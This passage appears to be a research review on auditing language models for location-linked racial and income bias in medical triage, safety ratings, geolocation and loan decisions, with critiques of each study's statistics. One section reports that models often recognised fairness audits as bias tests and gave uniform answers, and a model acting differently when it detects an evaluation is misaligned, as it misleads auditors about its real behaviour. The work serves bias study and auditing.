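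The race a model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the researchers meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it took a user to be Black rather than white, while the intended race had no detectable effect. The prompt's reading difficulty also affected answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. A cue can therefore produce a disparity even when the model shows no sign of inferring the user's race.

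Location was not one of the four cues. The salary and legal prompts named a city, but it was the same in all the versions compared, so the results do not measure how models respond to places. They still give good reason not to treat a place as interchangeable with a name or a label.

A place is probably a weak signal of an individual's race, since most neighborhoods are mixed. These models usually didn't infer that a user was Black even from first names chosen for their strong racial associations. If a location audit finds no disparity, the model may not have connected the place with race. A place also carries more information that can properly affect the answer, such as local salaries and labor laws, so an auditor can't assume that users in different cities should get the same advice.

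Location cues may not be interchangeable. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) reports that smaller models respond to a neighborhood's name but hardly at all to its coordinates. Models may respond differently again to a stated minority share, as in the loan files of Agarwal and colleagues.

### When a ZIP code is the only clue

*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) directly compared stated and implied cues. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea, symptoms that call for urgent evaluation. Some versions added a fact about the patient's insurance, work or housing. All three models' recommendations varied with these facts. For example, Claude recommended the emergency room for 63% of patients with private insurance and 100% of uninsured patients.

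Other versions added only a ZIP code, from six pairs of richer and poorer areas. Gemini recommended the emergency room to 75.1% of patients from the poorer ZIP codes and 63.7% of those from the richer ones, and the rate was higher for the poorer area in every pair. The other two models showed no reliable difference, but Claude's result is weak evidence that it ignores ZIP codes. Its reported gap of 0.1 points could have a p-value of 0.31 only if nearly all its recommendations were the same, which left little room for the ZIP code to change them.

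Wong attributes Gemini's shift to income and suggests that its advice reflects an assumption that poorer patients will struggle to get follow-up care. The fame of some ZIP codes seems an unlikely explanation, because the gap also appeared for little-known ones in Houston and Philadelphia. But the study did not control for racial composition or population density, which may also differ between the paired areas, so changing the ZIP code could have altered the medical advice because of race, income or another trait of the area.

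None of Gemini's 2,100 explanations in the ZIP code test mentioned income, access to care or location, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

### Location in a user profile

Many chat services automatically give the model a user's location, which can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, asked five models 100 such questions for each of 193 countries. When asked for "a metaphor involving time" for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B described a tide rising there.

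The researchers put the country in a short profile above the user's message, in the system prompt (the service's standing instructions to the model), or in both. They counted an answer if it contained the country's name or a part of that name longer than three letters.

| Model | Both | System prompt | Profile above message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
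| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

Without any location, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. Llama's rate rose from 0.04% to as much as 31.7%. The 22.3% figure for Llama is doubtful because Col and Chan also report 1,714 answers out of 19,300 for that condition, which would be 8.9%. The counts for Llama's other two conditions match their percentages.

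Claude mentioned the user's country about four times as often when the location cue appeared above the message as when it appeared in the system prompt. An audit that puts the cue in one position may therefore not predict the behavior of a service that puts it in the other. The method also misses some references to the country, since an answer that mentioned only Bishkek would not count for a user in Kyrgyzstan.

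Answers mentioned the user's country most often when it was in Oceania and relatively rarely when it was in Asia. National income and internet use did not predict the rate of mentions, but the rate was slightly lower for countries with higher university enrollment (ρ = −0.20). Training two of the models to give the same neutral answer regardless of country made almost no difference.

Col and Chan kept the location field but filled it with "Unknown" to separate the effect of the profile's format from that of the country. They counted 0.5% to 2.9% of Llama's answers as place references, 12 to 72 times the rate with no location field. Some models wrote about "Unknown locals" or a "kingdom of Unknown". The format alone can therefore lead a model to treat whatever fills the field as a place.

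The multiples of 12 and 72 overstate how well the control measures this effect. The researchers counted answers containing the word "Unknown" in the "Unknown" condition, but answers containing country names in the condition without a location. A better comparison would count the same words in both. The control also doesn't show that an empty field makes models mention real places more often. Even if we accept the control's results, its highest rate is less than a tenth of the rate with a real country, so the country's name accounts for most of the effect.

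If an answer mentions the user's country, an auditor can tell that the location cue affected it. The cue can also affect an answer without such a mention, as Gemini's explanations in the ZIP code test illustrate. Mentioning the country is not in itself a bias, and some users may welcome it.

### From people to places

Models also make the opposite association, from people to places. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) tested systems that guess where a photograph was taken. They used an image generator to add a person to each of 329 photographs from seven parts of the world. They varied the person's apparent race (seven categories), gender and clothing, which gave 28 edited versions of each photograph, all with the same correct location.

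Three systems built to guess locations and four general models that accept images all became less accurate. The share of guesses within 2,500 kilometers of the right place fell by 16 to 47%. For GeoCLIP, one of the specialized systems, it fell from 81.9% to 55.3%.

A person also covers part of the scene, and the editing can alter the rest. To measure these effects, the researchers masked the same area in the original and edited photographs. They attribute about 8.5 points of GeoCLIP's 26.6-point drop to the hidden scenery, 0.7 to changes in the background, and the remaining 17.4 to the person, split almost equally between the face and other features such as clothing and body.

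Many wrong guesses moved toward a region the researchers had linked with the person's apparent race. When a system had originally placed a photograph outside that region, adding the person moved the guess into it in 28 to 35% of cases for the specialized systems and 16 to 24% for the general ones. GeoCLIP's rate was 29%, close to the 31% of its correct guesses that the added person moved out of the right region. The similarity suggests that most displaced guesses went toward the person's supposed region of origin instead of scattering at random. Landmarks weakened the effect but did not remove it.

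This is strong evidence that these systems associate appearance with geography, since the place did not change. It is weaker evidence about what a place name in a text prompt conveys, because a model may use an association more readily in one direction than in the other, and because the general models in the main test were small open ones.

### Rating, ranking and obvious tests

Even with the right cue, the way an auditor asks the question may affect the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid in which names signaled race. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants when the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants, with no effect for Black claimants.

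Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and chose their main test before collecting the data. They did not find the reversal. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants differed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

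The interval for the main test includes a reversal as large as the one Lukk found. A later extension with more hiring applications ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions. In hiring, the rating advantage for Black applicants was about half what Lukk had reported. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, so Lukk's reversal may partly result from forcing models to put equal candidates in order.

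The order of the applications mattered at least as much as race in the estimates. Being listed first gave an application an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance.

In one experiment, the models ranked four copies of an application equal every time when the copies differed only in a name signaling race, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described both kinds of comparison as bias tests 89% of the time. The neighborhoods were matched to be irrelevant to the decision, so the ties do not show that models ignore a neighborhood's racial makeup. An auditor who lists one application four times with different neighborhoods may get four equal ranks that don't show whether the neighborhood affects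 the model's decisions.

Vohra and Ravikiran made their bias test harder to recognize by having models rank applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at every quality level and list position. The models then described the request as a bias test only 2% of the time. An auditor could rotate neighborhoods through quality levels and list positions in the same way.

The rotation of names or locations across applications must be balanced. In a side test of different instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. New wording appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 points when they compared the same applications. The risk is greater with real files, because applicants from two neighborhoods usually differ in income and debts.

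### Checking a location cue before an audit

An auditor can begin by asking the model what it infers about an area's residents, including their race, income and politics, and whether the area is rural. The auditor should ask these questions in a separate session so that they don't affect the audited answers, and should ask open questions before offering choices. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models labeled 74% of rankings with no demographic contrast as fairness tests when given a list of possible purposes, compared with 5% when answering in their own words.

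Lin and colleagues offer a way to compare the answers for two sets of places. They measure the total variation distance between traits that should have stayed the same:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | first set) − P(z | second set)|

Here z ranges over the possible answers. Suppose an auditor wants two sets of places that differ in race but not income. The model describes the typical resident as poor, middle-income or rich in 60%, 30% and 10% of answers for the first set, and in 20%, 50% and 30% for the second. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the cue also changes what the model infers about income. Chance variation makes the distance positive even between two batches of answers about the same places, so the auditor should use that distance as a baseline.

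Each group also needs many places, because any single place may be known for a famous university or a notorious crime. Collecting more answers about the same few places does not solve this. In the ZIP code test, GPT-5.4-mini's pooled difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only two of the six pairs differed in the expected direction. Gemini's p-value was about one in seven million, but it was calculated as if every answer were separate evidence. If each pair were equally likely to differ in either direction, all six would differ in the same direction by chance one time in 32. That probability is a better guide to whether the result would hold for other ZIP codes.

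Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, similarly recommend several names per group. They also advise auditors to report how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, and cite a clinical system that changed its answer in 8.7% of repeated pairs. A location effect below that rate could be random variation.

To separate traits, an auditor can choose places that combine them differently. The table gives invented average scores for four kinds of neighborhood.

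| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black | 60 | 68 |
| Mostly white | 62 | 70 |

Comparing only poor Black neighborhoods with rich white ones gives a gap of 10 points. Comparing all four combinations of race and income level shows that race accounts for 2 points at either income level and income for 8. The four groups of places may still differ in rurality, climate and politics, so the auditor should match places on these as well or vary them one at a time. Some combinations are rare, and the model may treat a prompt that invents one as implausible.

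The auditor should run the same prompts with no location field, with a placeholder in the field, and with real places. The difference between the first two conditions shows the effect of the format, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of naming a place. The auditor should measure the same outcome in all three, such as the approval rate or the recommended salary. The auditor should also try several placeholders, such as "not provided" and an invented town, in case the model reacts to one word.

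## Asking models to rate and describe places

An auditor can ask a model directly to rate a place. Manvi and colleagues asked five models from 2023, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, to rate 2,000 inhabited locations around the world. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places, and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to every other inhabited location on Earth.

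Six of the topics had correct answers, such as rainfall and infant mortality, and the models' ratings followed the true values with rank correlations of up to 0.89. Five others had no correct answers: the average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of residents. Manvi and colleagues reasoned that an unbiased model would rate every place the same on these topics, answer at random or refuse, so they counted any geographic pattern as bias. They used infant survival as a measure of living conditions, and all five models tended to rate residents higher where more infants survive. The correlation between intelligence ratings and infant survival was 0.67 for Gemini Pro and 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo. The lowest ratings were mainly in Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East.

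To take account of the size of the differences as well, the researchers combined the correlation with two other quantities in a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the ratings from their mean), and a is the share of prompts that the model answers. A model with a MAD of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 scores 0.6 if it answers every prompt and 0.15 if it refuses half of them. Averaged over the five topics, Gemini Pro scored 0.54, Mixtral 8x7B 0.32, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.19, GPT-4 Turbo 0.10 and Llama 2 70B 0.09.

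A low score can therefore come from frequent refusals or nearly constant ratings, even if the underlying association exists. GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings correlated at only 0.10 with infant survival when the researchers took its most likely answer, but at 0.55 when they averaged the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a model rates two towns either 5 or 6, with a 10% chance of a 6 for one and 15% for the other, a user would usually see a 5 for both, but the averages would be 5.10 and 5.15. Weighted averages can detect differences too small to affect most conversations, so an auditor who uses them should also report the size of the differences.

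As with other comparisons between countries, the correlation also doesn't show which trait of poorer places the models respond to. Infant mortality predicted the ratings better than population density, night-time lights or the extent of buildings did, but none of these variables measures race or religion.

Models newer than those from 2023 also show this pattern. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested six "decision models" on the same 2,000 locations. Decision models return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. One of the six was a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. All six rated poorer places lower on all five subjective topics, which Wongso and colleagues attribute largely to the general-purpose models that decision models are built from. The ratings were probability-weighted averages, and the four open models had no way to refuse,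 so the result is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its effect on ordinary users.

### Forcing a choice between two places

Models often avoid insulting comparisons when they can answer freely. In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham prevented this by making GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, choose between two places and reply with only a name. Between March and May 2025, they asked it 20.3 million of these questions on 311 topics, including safety, bread and where people are smarter. The places included 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, British and American cities, and neighborhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

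The researchers asked the model about every pair of places twice, reversing the order the second time, because it sometimes favored whichever place came first. For each pair, a place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose it neither time, and otherwise got zero points. A country that won 120 of its 196 pairings, lost 50 and tied 26 would score 70.

The model placed every high-income country in the top group for "smarter" and most African countries in the lowest, with Chad last. Within Brazil, it favored richer states such as São Paulo over Amazonas and Maranhão, where more residents are Black, mixed-race or Indigenous. Among neighborhoods, it tended to choose whiter or more affluent ones as having more beautiful people.

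The large number of questions makes the evidence on neighborhoods look stronger than it is. Kerche and colleagues describe their discussion as interpretive and did not calculate how closely the rankings follow race or income. Forced choices turn small preferences into large differences in rank, since a place that the model slightly prefers every time ranks first. The model could also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rankings do not reflect a single scale. About 16% of country comparisons ended in a tie or refusal, most often on insulting topics such as stupidity and ugliness.

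Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings by five overlapping kinds of bias. "Availability bias", for example, favors places with plentiful English text, and "trope bias" repeats clichés about a country. These explanations are plausible but difficult to test from answers alone. The researchers attribute many African countries' low rankings for being "artsy" to scarce data, but they also suggest that scarce data can raise a country's rank, as when a few world-famous musicians dominate a model's training text about Nigeria. Because this explanation fits both outcomes, it can't predict how a model will rank an untested place.

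Newer models also rate people differently by region. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits from 1 to 5. For every model and trait, the highest- and lowest-rated regions were at least 1 point apart. Ratings for competence traits, such as intelligence and ambition, rose with a region's economic output, income and broadband access, while ratings for warmth fell slightly. The models' competence rankings were similar, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 for every pair.

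Di and colleagues then made the models choose between two candidates who differed only in their home region, for purposes such as university admission, a job or a romantic relationship. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won all of its comparisons and another lost all of its own. Because the models had to pick one candidate, these results don't show how often region would decide a real application. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their hiring tests, and the models ranked applications that differed only in neighborhood as equal.

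### Uneven knowledge of places

A model may also serve some places badly because it knows little about them. Auditors can measure this with factual questions, where they don't have to assume what an unbiased answer would look like. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. If a model's answer is a and the true figure is b, the error is

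|a − b| / max(a, b)

so an answer of 8 million for a country of 10 million people has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. By income, it rose from 0.346 for the richest group of countries to 0.480 for the poorest.

Part of the gap may come from the error measure. Carbon dioxide emissions per person contributed heavily to the gap, and emissions are very low in many poor countries. Answering 0.2 metric tons when the true figure is 0.1 gives an error of 0.5, while missing by the same amount for a country that emits 15 tons gives an error below 0.01. But the gap also appeared for most of the other statistics, so the measure is unlikely to explain all of it.

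Internet access nearly removed the income gap in Cohere's Command, the only model that Moayeri and colleagues could compare with and without it. The model's average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between the best- and worst-served income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Searching the internet can therefore at least partly fix a model's lack of knowledge when the facts have been published. It can't correct a rating of residents' morality in the same way, because no true figure exists.

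Models also know little about individual American counties. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 14,782 questions about 526 counties. The questions were drawn from census data, local news and Reddit forums. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. Web search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but lowered the GPT models' accuracy by 11.4%, so the large gain in the World Bank test may not carry over to local facts, which are scattered across small websites.

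Models do not always know more about cities than about rural areas. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions from sources including local news and social media. The models did better on urban areas than rural ones when the questions came from local news, but worse when they came from social media. The researchers attribute the second result to the slang and conversational complexity of densely populated areas. An audit using only news could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one using only Reddit about which areas models neglect.

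### Is it safe to walk there at night?

Safety is a more useful test of stereotypes than morality or beauty, because auditors can compare a model's ratings with recorded crime. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Huy Nguyen and Yue Lin asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighborhoods of Los Angeles. Six of the models date from 2024, and the seventh, DeepSeek V4, from 2026. The models answered with a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). Nguyen and Lin averaged the ten possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and compared the averages with violent crimes per 1,000 residents.

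The prompts identified each neighborhood by its name, its coordinates or both. Given only coordinates, six of the seven models rated every location in Chicago almost the same, with standard deviations of 0.13 points or less, while GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.67 points. With names, the standard deviations ranged from 0.20 to 1.67 points across the seven models, and GPT-4o's was 1.49. The other six models seem unable to infer from coordinates what they associate with a neighborhood's name.

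The names conveyed real information about risk. In Chicago, all seven models gave lower ratings to areas with more violent crime, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.80. In Los Angeles, six models had correlations from −0.38 to −0.73, while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had no clear relation to crime.

### Separating stereotype from risk

A model that tracks crime will also rate mostly Black or Hispanic neighborhoods lower wherever these have more recorded crime. To find out whether the ratings were lower than crime would justify, Nguyen and Lin fitted a regression in each city:

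rating = β₀ + β₁ z(crime) + β₂ z(share) + β₃ z(log income) + error

"Share" is the percentage of residents who are Black in Chicago and Hispanic in Los Angeles. The function z subtracts a variable's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts all three variables on a common scale. β₂ is the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the group's share, at the same crime rate and average income. A negative value means the model rates neighborhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents as less safe than their crime and income would predict.

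The researchers also directly compared pairs of Los Angeles neighborhoods with similar crime rates, one at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%. They chose the set of pairs with the smallest total difference in crime, then discarded any pair whose crime rates differed by more than half a standard deviation. This left 28 pairs with an average difference of about 9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the regressions. The last column is the average rating of the more Hispanic neighborhood minus that of its partner.

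| Model | β₂, Chicago (percent Black) | β₂, Los Angeles (percent Hispanic) | Matched pairs, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.13) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 (−0.12 to +0.23) | −0.29 (−0.40 to −0.18) | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 (−0.17 to +0.23) | −0.19 (−0.35 to −0.03) | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.69) | −0.62 (−0.87 to −0.37) | −1.24 |
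| GPT-4o-mini | +0.14 (−0.10 to +0.43) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.25) | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.33 (−0.54 to −0.07) | −0.49 (−0.67 to −0.31) | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | +0.13 (−0.20 to +0.50) | −0.52 (−0.74 to −0.30) | −2.30 |

In Los Angeles, all seven models gave lower ratings to more Hispanic neighborhoods under both methods, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Nguyen and Lin illustrate the size of the effect with two neighborhoods that have the same crime rate and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%. GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points less safe. This figure appears to be a prediction from the regression, not a comparison of two real neighborhoods. By the same calculation, the gap is 1.35 points for DeepSeek V4 and 1.62 for Qwen2.5-14B.

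The researchers conclude that they cannot separate stereotype from risk in Chicago, because the correlation between percent Black and violent crime there is 0.75. Crime therefore accounts for 56% of the variation in percent Black, and a model that responds only to crime would give much the same ratings as one that responds only to race. Because the city is segregated, few high-crime areas have a small Black population and can be compared with mostly Black ones. Matching produced only eight pairs, and even these differed by an average of 28.5 violent crimes per 1,000 residents. Within the pairs, three of the seven models rated the area with more Black residents slightly higher, and no model's average gap was clearly different from zero.

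The Chicago regression is more informative than this suggests. Correlation between two explanatory variables makes estimates less precise, but it doesn't pull them toward zero. For four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4, the Chicago and Los Angeles intervals in the table do not overlap. If the regression is sound, the penalty for percent Black in Chicago is smaller than the penalty for percent Hispanic in Los Angeles, and there may be no Chicago penalty. If the regression is unsound, perhaps because it omits something important about the neighborhoods, the Los Angeles estimates are also in doubt. Only GPT-4o shows a clear penalty in both cities.

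### Wording, fame and policing

Nguyen and Lin repeated the experiment with ten versions of the prompt, including some that asked about a child walking or someone renting, or reversed the scale. In Chicago, four models rated higher-crime areas lower in all ten versions, and adding the name lowered their ratings more where more residents were Black. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave every neighborhood the same rating in four versions.

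A neighborhood's fame doesn't explain the results either. When they analyzed the effect of names, the researchers controlled for each name's Wikipedia page views and its frequency in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. For GPT-4o-mini in Los Angeles, the coefficient for percent Hispanic barely changed, from −0.62 to −0.63.

A more serious objection is that crime records partly reflect where police patrol. Officers discover most drug and trespassing offenses themselves, so these counts rise when more officers are present. Homicides are usually discovered in almost any neighborhood, regardless of how many officers patrol it. If the models' ratings only reflected heavy policing, neighborhoods with more police-discovered offenses should get lower ratings than others with the same homicide rate.

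In Los Angeles, all seven models gave lower ratings to places with higher homicide rates when the rate of police-discovered offenses was held constant, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.73. At a given homicide rate, places with more police-discovered offenses got slightly higher ratings (+0.10 to +0.23). Results in Chicago were similar for most models, but the test is weak there because the two rates are highly correlated (0.89). The correlation is only 0.18 in Los Angeles, but the count of police-discovered offenses there is small, leaves out drug offenses and consists mostly of trespassing.

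This is reasonable evidence that the models' caution is more closely related to serious violence than to police activity. It doesn't establish that the penalty for Hispanic neighborhoods would remain if the Los Angeles regression used homicide instead of all violent crime. Nguyen and Lin mapped the areas that GPT-4o-mini rated less safe than their homicide rates predict, and these were still concentrated on Chicago's mostly Black South and West Sides. But the map does not control for income.

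### Moving the name and stating the crime level

Two further experiments changed the prompt for GPT-4o-mini. In the first, the researchers paired each neighborhood's name with the wrong city, asking, for example, about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", although Englewood is in Chicago. The ratings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.89 between the original and transplanted ratings in both cities. The transplanted ratings still correlated with crime in the neighborhood's actual city.

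The transplant shows that the model's response depends mostly on the neighborhood's name, not the city attached to it. This does not rule out real differences between neighborhoods as the explanation, although the researchers conclude that it does. GPT-4o-mini may recognize Englewood as a Chicago neighborhood and treat the wrong city as an error. Its associations with the name may then include facts about the real place that have nothing to do with race, such as its crime rate.

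In the other experiment, the prompt included the neighborhood's crime rank within its city. If GPT-4o-mini had penalized Hispanic neighborhoods only because it overestimated their crime, this should have removed the penalty. In Los Angeles, the correlation between percent Hispanic and the change in rating caused by the name instead strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68, and neighborhoods with a higher percentage of Hispanic residents still received lower ratings at the same stated crime level. In Chicago, the corresponding correlation with percent Black weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. Disclosing the crime rank did not eliminate the disparities, but it might have helped more than these figures suggest, because correlations do not show whether the gaps in points became smaller.

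Removing the neighborhood's name isn't a good remedy either. When models were given only coordinates, the gap between matched neighborhoods disappeared for every model except GPT-4o, but most models also rated safe and dangerous neighborhoods nearly the same. Such ratings are no use to someone planning a walk home. A developer could instead withhold the name and supply the crime figures. Nguyen and Lin disclosed crime levels only alongside names, so we don't know whether this would remove the bias and keep the ratings accurate.

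### Is ethnicity the cause?

The models rated heavily Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles as less safe than recorded violence and average income would predict. It is harder to show that residents' ethnicity caused the lower ratings, because nobody can assign residents to neighborhoods at random, and neighborhoods with the same crime rate can differ in many other ways.

Income is the most obvious difference. The researchers matched neighborhoods on crime rates but not on income, which varies considerably with the Hispanic share, so DeepSeek V4's gap of 2.30 points between matched neighborhoods may include a penalty for poverty. The regression controls for income and gives a smaller gap of 1.35 points in the example above, although the two figures are not based on exactly the same neighborhoods. For Qwen2.5-14B, the regression gives the larger gap. The regression also assumes that ratings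 change steadily with the logarithm of average income. If ratings change more sharply among very poor neighborhoods, some of that change could appear as an effect of ethnicity.

Recorded violent crime is also an imperfect measure of the risk to someone walking at night. It covers all hours and includes violence between partners, much of which happens at home. The rates are per resident, which overstates the danger in entertainment and shopping districts, where many of the victims may be visitors. If such districts tend to have fewer Hispanic residents, matching would pair them with residential Hispanic neighborhoods where the risk to each person on the street is higher, and the models' lower ratings of those neighborhoods would be partly right. Night-time street robberies per pedestrian would be a better measure, but cities rarely count pedestrians.

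Other differences between neighborhoods remain unmeasured, such as street lighting, empty buildings and how many people are out after dark. A lower rating could be justified if Hispanic neighborhoods are worse on any of these than other neighborhoods with the same level of crime and income. Testing more models would not rule this out, since they would all be rating the same neighborhoods.

The regression, the matched pairs and the effect of adding the name are less independent than Nguyen and Lin suggest when they call them three independent estimates that agree. All three use the same ratings of the same neighborhoods, and the regression and the pairs depend on the same crime counts. The effect of the name is the rating with the name minus the rating with coordinates. Since the coordinate ratings are nearly constant for most models, this difference varies between neighborhoods in almost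 the same way as the rating with the name.

An auditor could vary ethnicity alone by describing an unnamed neighborhood with a fixed crime rate, income and street conditions, and changing only the stated Hispanic share. This would test whether the model responds to ethnicity when the prompt mentions it, although a real user who types a neighborhood's name gives no such figure. The cause may matter less to residents and shop owners than the size of the error, because they lose visitors and customers if a chatbot exaggerates the neighborhood's danger, whether it was reacting to ethnicity or to poverty.

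### Do better-informed models show more bias?

Nguyen and Lin also report that models with more geographic knowledge penalize these neighborhoods more, and warn that the problem may grow as models improve. They tested whether models could place neighborhoods in the right part of the city and whether they could tell real names from invented ones, such as Ferncroft Heights. In Los Angeles, the models that located neighborhoods most accurately also showed the strongest link between percent Hispanic and the effect of the name (ρ = −0.94, p = 0.002). In Chicago, the correlation was −0.47 and not statistically significant. For recognizing real names, the correlations were −0.71 in Chicago and −0.75 in Los Angeles, neither significant at the 0.05 level.

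Each of these correlations is based on only seven models. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, so something other than knowledge may explain why some show a stronger link. The effect of the name is also not adjusted for crime. A better-informed model's ratings should follow actual crime more closely, so if crime is higher in more Hispanic neighborhoods, those ratings will be more strongly related to ethnicity even without a stereotype.

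The regression coefficients in the table, which are adjusted for crime and income, give weaker support. The rank correlation between the seven models' Los Angeles coefficients and their ability to recognize real Los Angeles names is −0.64, which is not statistically significant with only seven models. Qwen2.5-14B had the largest penalty but came fourth at recognizing names, while GPT-4o came first and had the third-largest penalty.

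## Changing only the neighborhood in a loan application

A model that rates a neighborhood as dangerous may still treat a loan applicant from there fairly. An auditor can test this with counterfactual pairs of applications, which differ only in the neighborhood. Social scientists ran similar experiments on people before anyone ran them on language models.

### Field experiments on people

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding or African American-sounding name, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The résumés also listed home addresses. In their 2003 working paper, they reported that applicants from better neighborhoods received more callbacks, and that this effect did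 not differ by race. The research center J-PAL, in its summary of the study, describes these neighborhoods as richer, more educated or whiter.

Because every name already suggested a race, employers had little need to guess it from the address. The address probably mattered for some other reason, such as what they assumed about people from poor areas. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a neighborhood's income from the effects of its education level or racial makeup.

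Neighborhoods can also affect much smaller transactions. In 2015 the sociologist Max Besbris and colleagues advertised used iPhones online and varied the seller's neighborhood. Advertisements from disadvantaged neighborhoods drew fewer replies, especially where most residents were Black. Rice University's *Sellers on classified ad websites favor buyers from affluent neighborhoods* (2019) describes a later study by Besbris in which researchers answered advertisements for used phones and signaled the buyer's race and neighborhood. Sellers favored buyers from affluent areas. Some sellers may have distrusted the buyer, and others may not have wanted to travel to the buyer's neighborhood.

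An employer who receives the same résumé twice with different addresses will get suspicious, so field experiments usually compare averages across many recipients. A language model keeps no memory of earlier sessions, so an auditor can give it both versions of an application and see whether the decision changes for that applicant.

### How the loan audit works

Agarwal and colleagues did this with mortgage applications from 2023, which lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). From 185,957 records they kept 42,436 applications for ordinary home purchase loans that a lender had denied, with at least one reason on file. They then took the applications from Black, Hispanic and Asian tracts and built each pair in four steps:

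1. They listed the mostly white tracts in the same metropolitan area.
2. They chose the one whose income, relative to the area's median, was closest to that of the original tract. If even the closest differed by more than 10%, they dropped the application.
3. They copied the application and replaced the tract's relative income and minority percentage with those of the white tract.
4. They asked a model to approve or deny each version and, if it denied one, to choose from nine standard reasons.

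This produced the 8,373 pairs. The income rule excluded about 53% of eligible applications from Hispanic tracts in Texas, so the Texas results may not hold for cities where few white neighborhoods are as poor as the Hispanic ones.

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on financial text. All have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers set each model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so different answers to two versions of an application could not be due to random variation. They ran every pair with no special instruction and with each of three instructions against bias, for a total of 267,936 decisions.

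### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed, because pairs with the same decision can't show whether minority tracts fared worse. The table shows the 373 pairs from Hispanic tracts in New York for Llama-3.1-8B. The totals follow from the published denial rates of 54.7% and 34.0%, but the four inner numbers are invented to fit those totals.

| | Denied with white tract | Approved with white tract | Total |
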